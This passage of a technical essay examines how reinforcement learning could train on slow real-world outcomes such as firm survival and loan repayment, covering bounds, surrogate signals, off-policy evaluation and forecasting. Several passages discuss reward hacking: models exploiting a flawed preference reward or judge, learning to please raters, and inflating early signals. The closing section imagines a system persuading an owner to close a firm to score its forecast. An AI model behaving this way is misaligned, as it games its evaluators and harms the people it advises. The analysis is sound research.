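| All 12 stages must succeed, 2 actions at each | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Loans take one two-hundredth of these times, so the longest, 480 years, becomes 2.4 years. National policy takes 5,000 times as long.

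The H²C/ε² formula doesn't include S, but it omits a logarithm that can grow with the number of unknown monthly contributions. With 100 states there are up to 6,000 contributions instead of 600, so the real requirement could rise as much as tenfold. The all-success row doesn't change because that problem has no noise to average out and no industries to tell apart.

More frequent decisions can raise the number of firms needed by less than a smaller ε or more states would. Under the MVP formula, which applies when the process repeats and the learner sees a reward at each step, 25,000 firms are enough for monthly decisions with 10 states. Switching to daily decisions alone multiplies that number by 2.4. Halving ε alone multiplies it by 3, and increasing the number of states to 100 alone multiplies it by 55, to about 1.4 million firms.

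The horizon matters more when those conditions fail. If transitions differ at every step, deciding daily requires 30 times as many firms as deciding monthly. With a single total score, doubling the number of decisions increases the number of firms needed as much as halving ε does.

A developer can reduce the effect of the number of states on the episodes required by describing states with shared features. The effect of the accuracy target is harder to reduce. Steier finds that, across the settings in his survey, measures of structure can replace S and A in the bounds, but the 1/ε² factor remains.

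Experiments with language models offer a rough parallel. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the benefit of adding environments with that of adding attempts. The fitted exponent was larger for environments in all 21 settings. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.36 for environments and 0.09 for attempts. If the error follows a power law with those exponents, doubling the number of environments reduces it by about 22%, and doubling the number of attempts reduces it by about 6%. Each environment in these experiments has its own tools and is broader than a state, so the numbers don't apply to firms.

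The same experiments suggest that relying on a single final score may increase the number of attempts needed by less in practice than in the worst case. Replacing that score with rewards along the way helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts, whereas the worst-case comparison for 12 decisions gave a factor of 12.

### What large training runs have used

The program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human examples. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it played 44 million training games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours.

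OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, trained for 180 days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that the system processed about 2 million time steps every 2 seconds and that a game lasts about 20,000 steps. At that rate, it processed the equivalent of about 780 million games. The number of separate games could be much lower, because one game can supply data for both sides and the system may have reused some data.

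Language models start with a great deal of knowledge, and their training runs use fewer attempts. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

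In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a language model made 640,000 attempts over 500 training steps to learn to use tools. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a much larger model trained mostly on programming tasks, with about 25,000 attempts per step. Its chart of the run covers 30 steps, or about 750,000 attempts.

A small model can improve with even fewer attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 7% to 41% in 50 steps, which used about 51,000 attempts. Some of that gain may have come from learning to finish an answer properly, since the share of attempts with no valid final answer started at 41% and later fell to 3%.

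The table converts these counts to years, assuming each attempt lasts a year and the developer can run either 5,000 or 1 million attempts at once.

| Run | Attempts | Years with 5,000 at once | Years with 1 million at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five (rough estimate) | 780 million | 156,000 | 780 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 8,800 | 44 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 4,200 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 1,065 | 5.3 |
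| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 30 steps | 750,000 | 150 | 1 |
| Tool-use model | 640,000 | 128 | 1 |
| 4-billion-parameter model, first 50 steps | 51,000 | 10 | 1 |

These figures assume that the developer can keep every place filled, but training normally starts a new batch only after the results of the previous one arrive. R1-Zero generated its attempts in 650 batches of 8,192. If each batch took a year, the run would last 650 years, even with room for a million attempts at once. The small model's first 50 steps would take 50 years.

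Larger batches would shorten the training time. Xiaomi's batches were about 25 times as large as the small model's. Its system could also learn from attempts that began up to four versions of the policy earlier, so 30 steps with year-long attempts might take seven or eight years instead of 30. But in Xiaomi's preliminary experiments, training with a standard update rule became less efficient as the batch size grew, and the team switched to a different rule before the main run.

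### Why these runs are not minimum requirements

The developers had little reason to limit the number of attempts. AlphaZero played a million games of chess about every 12 minutes. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage of training for its larger model, or about $3.50 per attempt if the 30 steps account for the whole cost. If each attempt instead involved a firm that needed a $10,000 guarantee, the same number of attempts would cost $7.5 billion.

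Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), explains that language-model developers could extend their reinforcement learning runs with little effect on total training computation because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of that total. In his illustration, a tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for the original training on text. He estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased the computing for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total.

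Some of the attempts also added little. The small model's accuracy levelled off after about 150 steps, or 154,000 attempts, yet the researchers used a version from step 460, after about 471,000. Ord's estimates suggest similarly diminishing returns. From OpenAI's published charts, he infers that raising a score on competition mathematics from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning. If the score rises steadily with each tenfold increase, 1% of the final amount of computing is enough to reach 50%, which is half of the gain. The share of attempts would differ, because later attempts tend to be longer.

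Better methods can also reduce the number of episodes required. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes Go-Exploit, a 2023 method that starts some games from positions partway through earlier ones. In Connect Four and small-board Go, it learned more from each game than AlphaZero did. This particular method can't be used with real firms.

In other respects, the counts may understate what real outcomes would require. A firm can fail after good advice, so its outcome is a less reliable signal than whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. OpenAI Five's designers also gave rewards for events during the game, such as collecting resources, as well as for the final result, and Berner and colleagues say these added rewards were important for successful training. Xiaomi's system left out groups of attempts that all passed or all failed, so it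 may have generated more attempts than its batches contained.

### Does scarcity rule out training on results that take years?

One view is that training on outcomes will remain limited to tasks with quick results, and that longer aims will have to rely on human judgement or proxies. Much of the case for this view comes from Ord, who argues in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that a model gets less information per unit of computing as tasks become longer. In a later paper, he adds that another millionfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the total cost of training by about a million.

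Ord does not conclude that longer aims must rest on human judgement. His calculations also concern computing, whereas an adviser to firms would run short of firms, since twelve recommendations a year take little computing to produce. He also allows that scoring partial success might provide more than one bit per attempt.

Developers' current practice fits the view better than Ord's calculations do. DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct answers on problems where answers could be checked. For general requests, it used a preference model based on 66,000 comparisons that an earlier DeepSeek model had judged. It included this preference reward only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward. Xiaomi says results are hard to check during training in areas such as scientific research and long game-development projects.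 For open-ended tasks without reliable rewards, it trained "teacher" models on synthetic demonstrations and had the main model learn from these teachers.

But these choices show only what developers find practical now, not that DeepSeek-AI and Xiaomi tried to collect year-long outcomes and failed. Their experience also shows a drawback of using a judge instead, since a model can learn to exploit a judge just as it can learn to please a rater.

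The opposing view is that worst-case bounds are a poor guide to a system that has already learned a great deal. The small model's progress is good evidence for part of this view. If its state is all the text so far and its actions are the possible next tokens, the number of combinations is so large that a formula like SA/ε² would rule out any progress in 51,000 attempts. The model improved anyway because its earlier training had greatly narrowed the search. The paper's subtitle describes what reinforcement learning added as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

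*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from the research organisation Epoch AI, casts doubt on extrapolating from past runs. It points out that his estimate comes from a few points on charts without numbers on one axis. It also cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which one training method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with each increase in computing. If the slope in Ord's example doubled, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much computing instead of 10,000. This argument is also about computing, and it doesn't address outcomes that take a year.

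Those who think scarcity rules out such training need to show, for a particular domain, that there would be too few outcomes even after existing knowledge had narrowed the choice to a handful of promising policies. This is easy for national policy, because comparing even two policies to within 0.1 takes about 200 results. Loans are too numerous for that argument, so they would have to argue that the rounds take too long or that conditions change too fast. New firms fall in between. At ε = 0.05, choosing among ten policies takes almost ten years' supply of firms, but a trial that detects a five-point difference between two policies needs only about 1,970 firms, or five months' supply. Those arguing from scarcity would also have to show that early signals and old records cannot make up the shortfall.

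Prior knowledge can shorten the list of policies worth trying, but the remaining comparisons still depend on late results that are as noisy as before. The small model's gain of 34 percentage points was also very large, and by the 1/ε² rule about 9 results are enough to detect it, compared with 400 for a gain of 5 points. If the system's knowledge is so good that no comparison is necessary, outcomes no longer serve as a check on it. This matters when outcomes are used because the system may have learned to please its raters.

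A large lender could test whether prior knowledge reduces the number of finished loans a learner needs. It could train a language model and a simple learner without prior knowledge on the same kinds of repayment decisions, then count how many finished loans each needed for the same improvement. A lender that opens a million accounts a year could start 51,000 loans in less than three weeks. It would have to train on a few large batches, because each revision would take a year and 50 successive revisions would take 50 years.

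## Using early signals in place of the late outcome

A loan's outcome takes a year to observe, but the lender has some evidence after a month. Some borrowers miss a payment in the first month, and old accounts show how often such borrowers go on to default. If the lender uses those accounts to predict each new loan's outcome and scores the loan by that prediction, it can revise its policy every month, and 50 revisions take about four years instead of 50. Statisticians call an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome a *surrogate*.

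### Scoring by prediction

Suppose the adviser's developer checks after one month whether a firm's orders are growing. Of last year's firms, 90% of those with growing orders survived the year, compared with 60% of the rest. The developer can then give each new firm a provisional score after a month: 0.9 if its orders are growing and 0.6 if they aren't. If orders grow in 50% of the firms that get the usual advice and 70% of those that get new advice, the predicted survival rates are 75% with the usual advice and 81% with the new advice.

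The prediction also removes noise. With the trial design used earlier, detecting that six-point difference takes about 1,490 firms using actual survival, but only about 180 using the provisional scores, because these scores leave out the luck of the remaining eleven months. Both benefits depend on the 90% and 60% being right for firms that follow the new advice.

The value estimates in temporal-difference learning are surrogates of this kind, because they stand in for a firm's final score. But each estimate depends on the advice the firm will receive later. If the adviser gets better at rescuing firms with shrinking orders, the 60% estimate becomes too low, even if nothing else in the economy changes.

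### When early signals shorten the wait

*Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) shows when early signals reduce the harm from delayed outcomes. In its model, the learner takes one action per episode, sees one of Z possible signals immediately and gets the outcome d episodes later. The action affects the outcome only through the signal.

If the link from signal to outcome is stable, the best achievable worst-case regret after K episodes with A actions grows as

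√((A + min{Z, d})K),

leaving out logarithms. If the link can change arbitrarily, the regret grows as √((A + d)K), the same as without signals.

Suppose firms with growing orders always have a 90% chance of survival. The developer learns this once from firms whose outcomes are known, and from then on needs only a month to find out whether new advice works. Now suppose the chance is 90% one year but 40% the next, because a fall in demand ruins firms that have just expanded. The developer can see that this year's advice increases orders, but can't tell whether it helps firms survive until this year's outcomes are known.

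The number of possible signals matters because the learner has to learn what outcome each one predicts. When a firm shows a signal that at least d finished firms have shown, Esposito and colleagues' method immediately uses the average outcome of those firms. Otherwise it waits for the firm's own outcome. In simulations with a delay of 100 episodes, the method's advantage over one that ignored signals shrank as the number of signals rose from 4 to 12. With 14 signals and a delay of only 4 episodes, it did worse than the one that ignored them.

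With 5 actions, 10 signals and 1,040 outstanding scores, the formula for a stable link gives an average loss of 0.1 per firm after 1,500 firms. For a changing link, this takes about 104,500 firms. The first figure leaves out the loss from learning what the signals mean. Esposito and colleagues prove that this loss can total about (d + 1)√Z, which takes about 33,000 firms to average out to 0.1 per firm. At 20 firms a week, that is 32 years, compared with 100 for a changing link.

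Only the link from signal to outcome has to be stable. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) gives the example of recommending books. The chance that a user downloads a book changes with its popularity, but people who have downloaded it may remain equally likely to read it. A learner that ignores downloads must wait out the full delay after every change in popularity. A learner that uses them waits out the delay only once, although its bound multiplies the delay by the number of signals. With 10 signals and a delay of 1,040 episodes, the delay adds about 10,400 to the bound. If the learner ignores the signals, the delay adds about 21,800 when conditions change 20 times, but only 4,200 when they change three times.

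Vernade and colleagues also tested what happens when part of the outcome bypasses the signal. When the signal was meaningful, one action earned 0.70 on average and another earned 0.42. In a random 30% of episodes, the signal was meaningless and the two actions earned 0.1 and 0.9, which made the second action slightly better overall (0.56 against 0.52). A standard method that ignored the signals learned this, but the method that relied on them did not. When only 10% of episodes bypassed the signal, the first action was better overall and both methods worked.

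### Predicting 60 days of podcast listening

Spotify uses early signals to recommend new podcasts. It measures success by the number of days a user listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A model that learns only from complete 60-day records cannot evaluate a show released last month.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that updates its estimate for each show every day. The researchers first used complete listening histories for 200 older shows to learn how listening on one day relates to listening on the others. For a new show, the method combines this pattern with the days observed so far to predict the 60-day total and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. In tests on later shows, the predictions were fairly accurate after 10 days.

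In simulations based on real listening records, the method did almost as well as one that saw all 60 days immediately. A simpler method that looked only at whether users returned on the second day kept choosing worse shows. Without the pattern learned from the older histories, the daily updates did only about as well as waiting 60 days.

Spotify then ran a two-month randomised test on hundreds of millions of users. Both versions of the recommender multiplied the chance that a user would try a show by the number of days the user was likely to listen after trying it. The number of days came from a simplified value function. The control version estimated it only from complete 60-day records, while the new version also used partial ones. For recently released shows, the new version increased listening days per recommendation by more than 50%. Across all shows the increase was 7%, although users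 tried slightly fewer new shows.

Even unlimited early data may leave a lot of uncertainty about a new show's late result. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the amount depends on the correlation, across shows, between the average early result and the average late result. If that correlation is 0.9, early data can reduce the standard deviation of the late average only to √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of its original value. If the correlation is 0.5, early data can reduce it only to 87%. For the adviser, the relevant correlation is across policies, because growing orders may predict very well which firms survive and still be a poor guide to which advice helps them survive.

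### The surrogate index

Waits can be much longer than 60 days. For public programmes whose effects take years to appear, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. The researcher needs an experiment that records each person's treatment and early measures, and older records that contain the early measures and the late outcome. The older records provide an estimate of

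μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average late outcome Y for people with early measures s and starting characteristics x. The estimated effect of the treatment is the average of μ among treated people minus its average among the others.

This equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random among people with the same starting characteristics. The early measures must predict the late outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the older records. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, so that among people with the same early measures and characteristics, knowing who received the treatment does not help to predict the outcome. The researcher cannot test this last assumption with these two sets of data alone, because the experiment does not include the late outcome.

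Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results from four places. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside and predicted them using records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. With six quarters of early data, their estimate came close to the measured effect on employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller. A direct measurement would need about 2.4 times as many participants to be as precise. But they needed the nine years of results to establish that six quarters were enough, so the method mainly benefits later programmes. They propose a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies.

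Predicting the late outcome can also work better than maximising an early version of it. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy trained to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. A policy trained on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue did better.

### When the signal improves and the outcome gets worse

An early measure can predict the outcome without causing it. Suppose half of the 30-point gap in survival arises because able owners tend to have growing orders and also tend to survive for other reasons. Advice that increases the share of firms with growing orders by 20 points then raises survival by 3 points instead of the predicted 6. If the advice relies on heavy discounts that drain cash and lower survival by 5 points, the net effect is a 2-point fall, but the prediction is still a 6-point rise. *Nonparametric Jackknife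 Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same two problems in online services, where hidden common causes can make a surrogate overstate an effect or get its direction wrong. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the index for cases with hidden common causes.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results Echt and colleagues published in 1991, is a well-known medical example in which improving an early signal did not improve the late outcome. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that drugs that suppress these beats would save lives. The investigators first gave patients the drugs, then randomised only those whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) assigned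 to encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) assigned to a placebo.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon in online services. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. The exceptions mostly involved pricing, aggressive charging in games and changes to content quality. For example, Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more content, but after two years they were less active.

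High rates of agreement can make a surrogate look better than it is. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares a surrogate index with two-month results at Netflix. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the two led to the same launch decision in 95% of tests. Yet the two-month results justified only 79% of the launches that the index indicated, and the index missed 35% of the changes worth launching. These figures imply that only about a tenth of the changes were worth launching. Never launching anything would therefore have been the right decision in about 90% of tests.

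### Why optimisation makes this worse

A surrogate can be reliable for most actions and still mislead a learner that searches for the highest predicted score. Suppose one kind of advice in 1,000 raises predicted survival by 20 points but lowers actual survival by 10, as very heavy discounts might, and no other advice raises predicted survival by more than 15. Any comparison that includes a harmful kind will then rank it first. The chance of including one is 1% for a consultant who compares ten kinds at random, 63% for a learner that compares 1,000, and nearly 100% for one that compares 10,000. Checking a random sample of advice would probably miss the problem.

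A learner can also arrive at such advice gradually. Each update makes it more likely to repeat actions that raised the prediction, whether they strengthened the firm or merely inflated its orders. The old records come mostly from firms whose orders grew for ordinary reasons, so their 90% survival rate predicts survival less accurately as more firms inflate their orders.

Training on raters' approval has the same weakness, because approval is itself an early signal of whether advice is good. Liang and colleagues showed raters simulated consequences first in their shopping experiment. This improves the signal, but a simulated consequence is still a surrogate, and its quality depends on the simulator. In the shopping task, the main consequence was whether a product had the features the customer required. A simulator of new firms would have to predict how customers and competitors respond over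 a year. If it overestimated the benefit of discounts, the raters would too, and the learner would be trained to recommend them. The shopping results do not show how accurate such a simulator would need to be.

### How many late outcomes are still needed

One set of finished firms can calibrate a surrogate for many later comparisons. With 10 kinds of signal and an allowed error of 0.1 in the predicted score for each, calibration requires about 100 finished firms per signal, or 1,000 in total. Reducing the allowed error to 0.05 raises the total to 4,000. Old records can supply these firms if the link between signal and outcome has not changed since. The rule that Esposito and colleagues use requires 1,040 finished firms per signal, or 10,400 in total, because it is designed to limit losses over a long run of decisions.

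A surrogate does not reduce the number of late outcomes needed to confirm that a particular policy works. A trial that can detect a five-point gain in survival still needs about 1,970 firms and a year. The developer saves time by running such trials less often.

| Schedule for 50 revisions | Firms in year-long trials | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revisions, one trial at the end | 1,970 | about 5 years |
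| Monthly revisions, a trial after every ten | 9,850 | about 9 years |
| A year-long trial for every revision | 98,500 | 50 years |

These times assume that enough firms can start at once and that the adviser's policy stays fixed during each trial. With fewer trials, the policy has more time to shift towards advice that inflates the early signal, so the fastest schedule also carries the greatest risk that the signal stops predicting the late outcome.

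Showing that a surrogate is reliable in general takes many such trials. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms often have too few long experiments to detect when a surrogate is misleading, even though large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year. Their participants generally preferred surrogates learned from experiments over ones learned from ordinary records, but few platforms have the large and varied set of long experiments this requires.

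To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the policies favoured by the surrogate do harm, the developer would need to test 59 of them and find none harmful, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. These should be policies that the learner found by maximising the prediction, because ordinary advice would rarely include the harmful kind. At 1,970 firms per policy, the trials need about 116,000 firms, which would take 23 years to enrol at 5,000 a year. A lender that opens a million accounts a year could enrol that many in about six weeks and have the results a year later.

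## Using past records, simulation and prior training to need fewer new outcomes

A lender that has run for years already knows how thousands of its loans turned out. If some past borrowers happened to get the treatment that a new policy recommends, their results can help evaluate that policy without waiting for new outcomes. Estimating the value of one policy from records collected under another is called *off-policy evaluation*.

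### Reweighting old records

The basic method is *importance weighting*. Each record gets a weight, which is the probability of its choices under the new policy, π, divided by their probability under the policy that produced the record, π₀:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / π₀(a_H | s_H)].

The average of weight times score then estimates the new policy's value. This works well when there is only one decision. Suppose the lender used to flip a coin to decide whether to phone or write to each late payer. Half of 100,000 records match a policy of always phoning. Those records get a weight of 2 and the others get 0, which leaves 50,000 useful results.

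Multiplying the ratios over many decisions can leave few usable records. If each past choice was a coin flip between two actions, about one record in 4,096 matches a given plan of 12 decisions, so 100,000 records give about 24 matches. The average of 24 pass/fail scores can have a standard error of 0.1. If each choice was made at random among five actions, 100,000 records would most likely contain no match.

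Records are more useful if people already did roughly what the new policy recommends. The table shows the expected number of matches among 100,000 records when the old choices agreed with the new policy at a fixed rate.

| Agreement at each decision | Matches, 12 decisions | Matches, 52 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0004 | practically 0 |
| 50% | 24 | practically 0 |
| 70% | 1,384 | 0.001 |
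| 90% | 28,000 | 417 |
| 99% | 89,000 | 59,000 |

This method can therefore test small changes to existing practice, but it provides very little information about a new strategy that differs from that practice every month.

### Sepsis treatment

Researchers have often tried these methods on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals have thousands of completed records in which doctors adjusted the treatment every few hours, and the main outcome is whether the patient survived. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. They divided each stay into 4-hour steps, 13 on average. Each step had 25 possible combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The only reward came at the end and depended on survival.

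One study trained a policy on 80% of its patients and tried to evaluate it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 of these had received the treatment the policy recommended at every step. About 21% of all the patients died, and at that rate the standard error for 25 patients is about 8 percentage points, which would hide most plausible improvements. The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps, because a short stay has fewer decisions that can differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

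Under one of the weighted estimates, never giving either treatment scored higher than every other policy. The only patients who matched that policy were those whom doctors left untreated, and they were at lower risk to begin with. An informal check was just as misleading. Mortality was lowest among patients whose dose was close to the learned policy's recommendation, but Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone.

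Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, examined the effect of dividing the same care into more decisions. They used 18,377 intensive-care stays and kept 15%, about 2,760, for the final test. The table gives the effective sample size, calculated from the importance weights, for policies trained and tested at the same step length.

| Length of a step | Effective sample size |
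|---|---|
| 8 hours | 306 |
| 4 hours | 162 |
| 2 hours | 81 |
| 1 hour | 48 |

Halving the step length cuts the usable evidence nearly in half. This is partly because Sun and Tang accepted a lower minimum effective sample size for shorter steps when selecting policies. Still, shorter steps increase the data needed far more here than under the horizon-free bounds, which apply to a learner that chooses its own actions. For one-hour steps, the estimated survival rate was 95.8%, with an interval from 93.5% to 97.9% that includes the clinicians' own rate of 94.1%.

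Other studies report a similar loss. In *Smart Imitator*, seven learned sepsis policies had effective sample sizes of 80 to 1,266, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians' own policy. A developer can avoid much of the loss by limiting when the system gives advice. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* describes a system for treating low blood pressure that gives advice only when similar patients had received several reasonable treatments. Its effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The drawback is that the system recommends nothing in the remaining cases.

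### Weighting states instead of histories

A whole history rarely matches, but single months match often. If past choices between two actions were coin flips, 100,000 firms provide 1.2 million monthly decisions, and about half of them agree with any given plan. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, use this by giving a weight to each step instead of each history. The weight is

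[d_π(s) / d_π₀(s)] × [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)],

where d_π(s) is how often the new policy would visit state s, and d_π₀(s) is how often the old one did. Only one ratio of action probabilities remains, however long the episode.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the saving with states arranged in a circle. Suppose the old policy moves clockwise 70% of the time and the new one moves anticlockwise 70% of the time. If the starting points are spread evenly, both policies visit every state equally often, so the first ratio is always 1. With 100,000 records, weighting whole 12-step histories gives an effective sample size of 112, while weighting single steps gives about 57,000 at each step.

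In most problems, nobody knows how often the new policy would visit each state. Liu and colleagues estimate this from the old records by searching for weights that satisfy a balance condition. In a process that runs indefinitely, the weighted flow of visits into each state must equal that state's weighted share of visits. In simulations of a taxi, a pendulum and traffic lights, their method generally beat methods that weight histories. With longer records, it improved while the others got worse.

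*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows, however, that weighting states does not always reduce the variance, even with the true ratios. The method also multiplies each step's weight by that step's reward. The adviser has only one score per year, so it would first have to divide that score into monthly contributions, as the methods for outcome-only feedback do. Ren and Xie's bound for fixed records, about 72,000 firms under random advice, already includes the firms needed for this step.

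A more basic requirement is that the state include everything relevant. Gottesman and colleagues assigned each patient's current measurements to one of 100 groups and trained a policy on those groups. When they repeated the grouping from other random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, so much of the advice depended on an arbitrary starting point.

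### Hidden causes

Old records can also mislead because doctors and business owners act on information that nobody writes down. Collecting more of the same records does not correct the resulting error. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that this error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

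Adapted to firms, their example again involves able owners whom the records do not identify. This time, the able half's firms survive, the others' firms fail, and hiring makes no difference. Able owners hire in 60% of months and the others in 40%. Among firms that hired in one given month, 60% survive. Among firms that hired in all 12 months, able owners outnumber the others by

(0.6 / 0.4)¹² ≈ 130 to 1,

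so more than 99% survive. The records therefore suggest that constant hiring almost guarantees survival, when the true rate is 50% under any policy. A million more records would only make the wrong answer more precise.

The problem is easier if a hidden cause affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues consider the first decision on antibiotics in sepsis, which may depend on an undiagnosed heart condition, and assume that doctors follow standard protocols afterwards. They limit how much the hidden cause can change the odds of choosing one action over another, and calculate the worst and best values consistent with that limit. In simulated sepsis cases, their method showed that giving antibiotics was better until the hidden cause was allowed to multiply the odds by 5.6, whereas a simpler bound failed at 1.75. The method relies on importance weights for the other decisions, and beyond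 about ten steps the records matched the new policy too rarely for good estimates.

A recent sepsis study shows how hard it is to rule out hidden causes. Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) used data on more than 14,000 patients to train a policy for when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. They projected that following the policy would reduce the odds of death by 19%. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) critique the study in *ABC’S of AI*. They praise its tests on three other sets of records but point out that the data lacked important influences, such as the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. A hidden factor associated with a 46% difference in the likelihood of both treatment and death could explain the whole projected benefit.

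Murray and colleagues also consider the benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest. Randomised trials of this type of drug found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval that includes no effect. Those trials did not test the learned timing, so the policy may still be better. Only a trial on new patients can show whether it is, and nobody had reported one.

Lenders and online platforms have an advantage if their software chose some past actions at random and recorded the probabilities, because no hidden trait of the customer could have influenced those choices. A developer who expects to reuse records should therefore save each action's probability along with the action. Conditions can still change after the records are made.

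### Learning to forecast

A system that only makes predictions can learn from past records without matching its actions to the ones people took, because its forecasts can be scored against any finished event. It could learn from all 509,000 firms that start in the US each year, if their records were available. A system that advises owners needs each owner's consent, which might limit it to 1% of new firms.

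*Future-as-Label* tests this approach on news events. The researchers froze a collection of news articles at a set date, generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next, and had a separate language model determine the answers from later articles. The training set contained 5,120 questions, which took days to several weeks to resolve. A model with 32 billion parameters made four forecasts for each question. Each forecast received a logarithmic score of ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not, where p was the stated probability. A forecaster maximizes its expected score under this rule by stating its true belief.

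The researchers then tested the model on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. They scored its forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Model, on Metaculus questions | Brier score | Calibration error |
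|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| 32 billion parameters, after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| 235 billion parameters, without this training | 0.211 | 0.191 |

The Brier score fell by 27%, and the calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) fell by half. On 500 new questions generated in the same way as the training set, the Brier score fell by 19%. These are large gains from about 5,000 outcomes, though the starting model did hardly better than someone who always answers 50%. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose system generated the data, so an independent replication would be valuable.

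Other teams have used resolved questions too. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) had a model write several forecasts with reasons, then trained it to imitate the ones that turned out well. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 110,000 questions matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1.

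When a model is trained on past events, their outcomes must not appear in its pretraining text, so *Future-as-Label* used only events that were resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. For questions that take a year to resolve, the developer would need either a model with a cutoff at least a year in the past or questions about events that the pretraining text does not cover. Events at most small firms probably qualify, since little is written about them.

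### From prediction to action

A good forecaster may still be a bad adviser. Forecasting requires the survival rate of firms that hired, while advising requires the survival rate if the adviser tells a firm to hire. In the example with able owners, a perfect forecaster would predict that firms that hire are more likely to survive. An adviser that used this forecast to choose actions would tell every firm to hire, which would not help any of them.

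Acting also changes which situations arise. If a forecaster is trained on ordinary firms, its training data include few that followed an unusual plan for a year, so its accuracy on past questions is weak evidence of how well it would forecast for such firms. Forecasting well also does not prove that the system can find better options, because a forecast only evaluates an option that someone has already thought of.

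If the same system forecasts and acts, the scoring rule can reward it for making outcomes more predictable, even when that causes harm. Suppose a firm has a 50% chance of survival. A 50% forecast gets an average logarithmic score of −0.69. If the system instead persuades the owner to close the firm and then forecasts failure with near certainty, it scores just below the maximum of 0. *Future-as-Label* avoids this problem because the model does not affect the events it forecasts.

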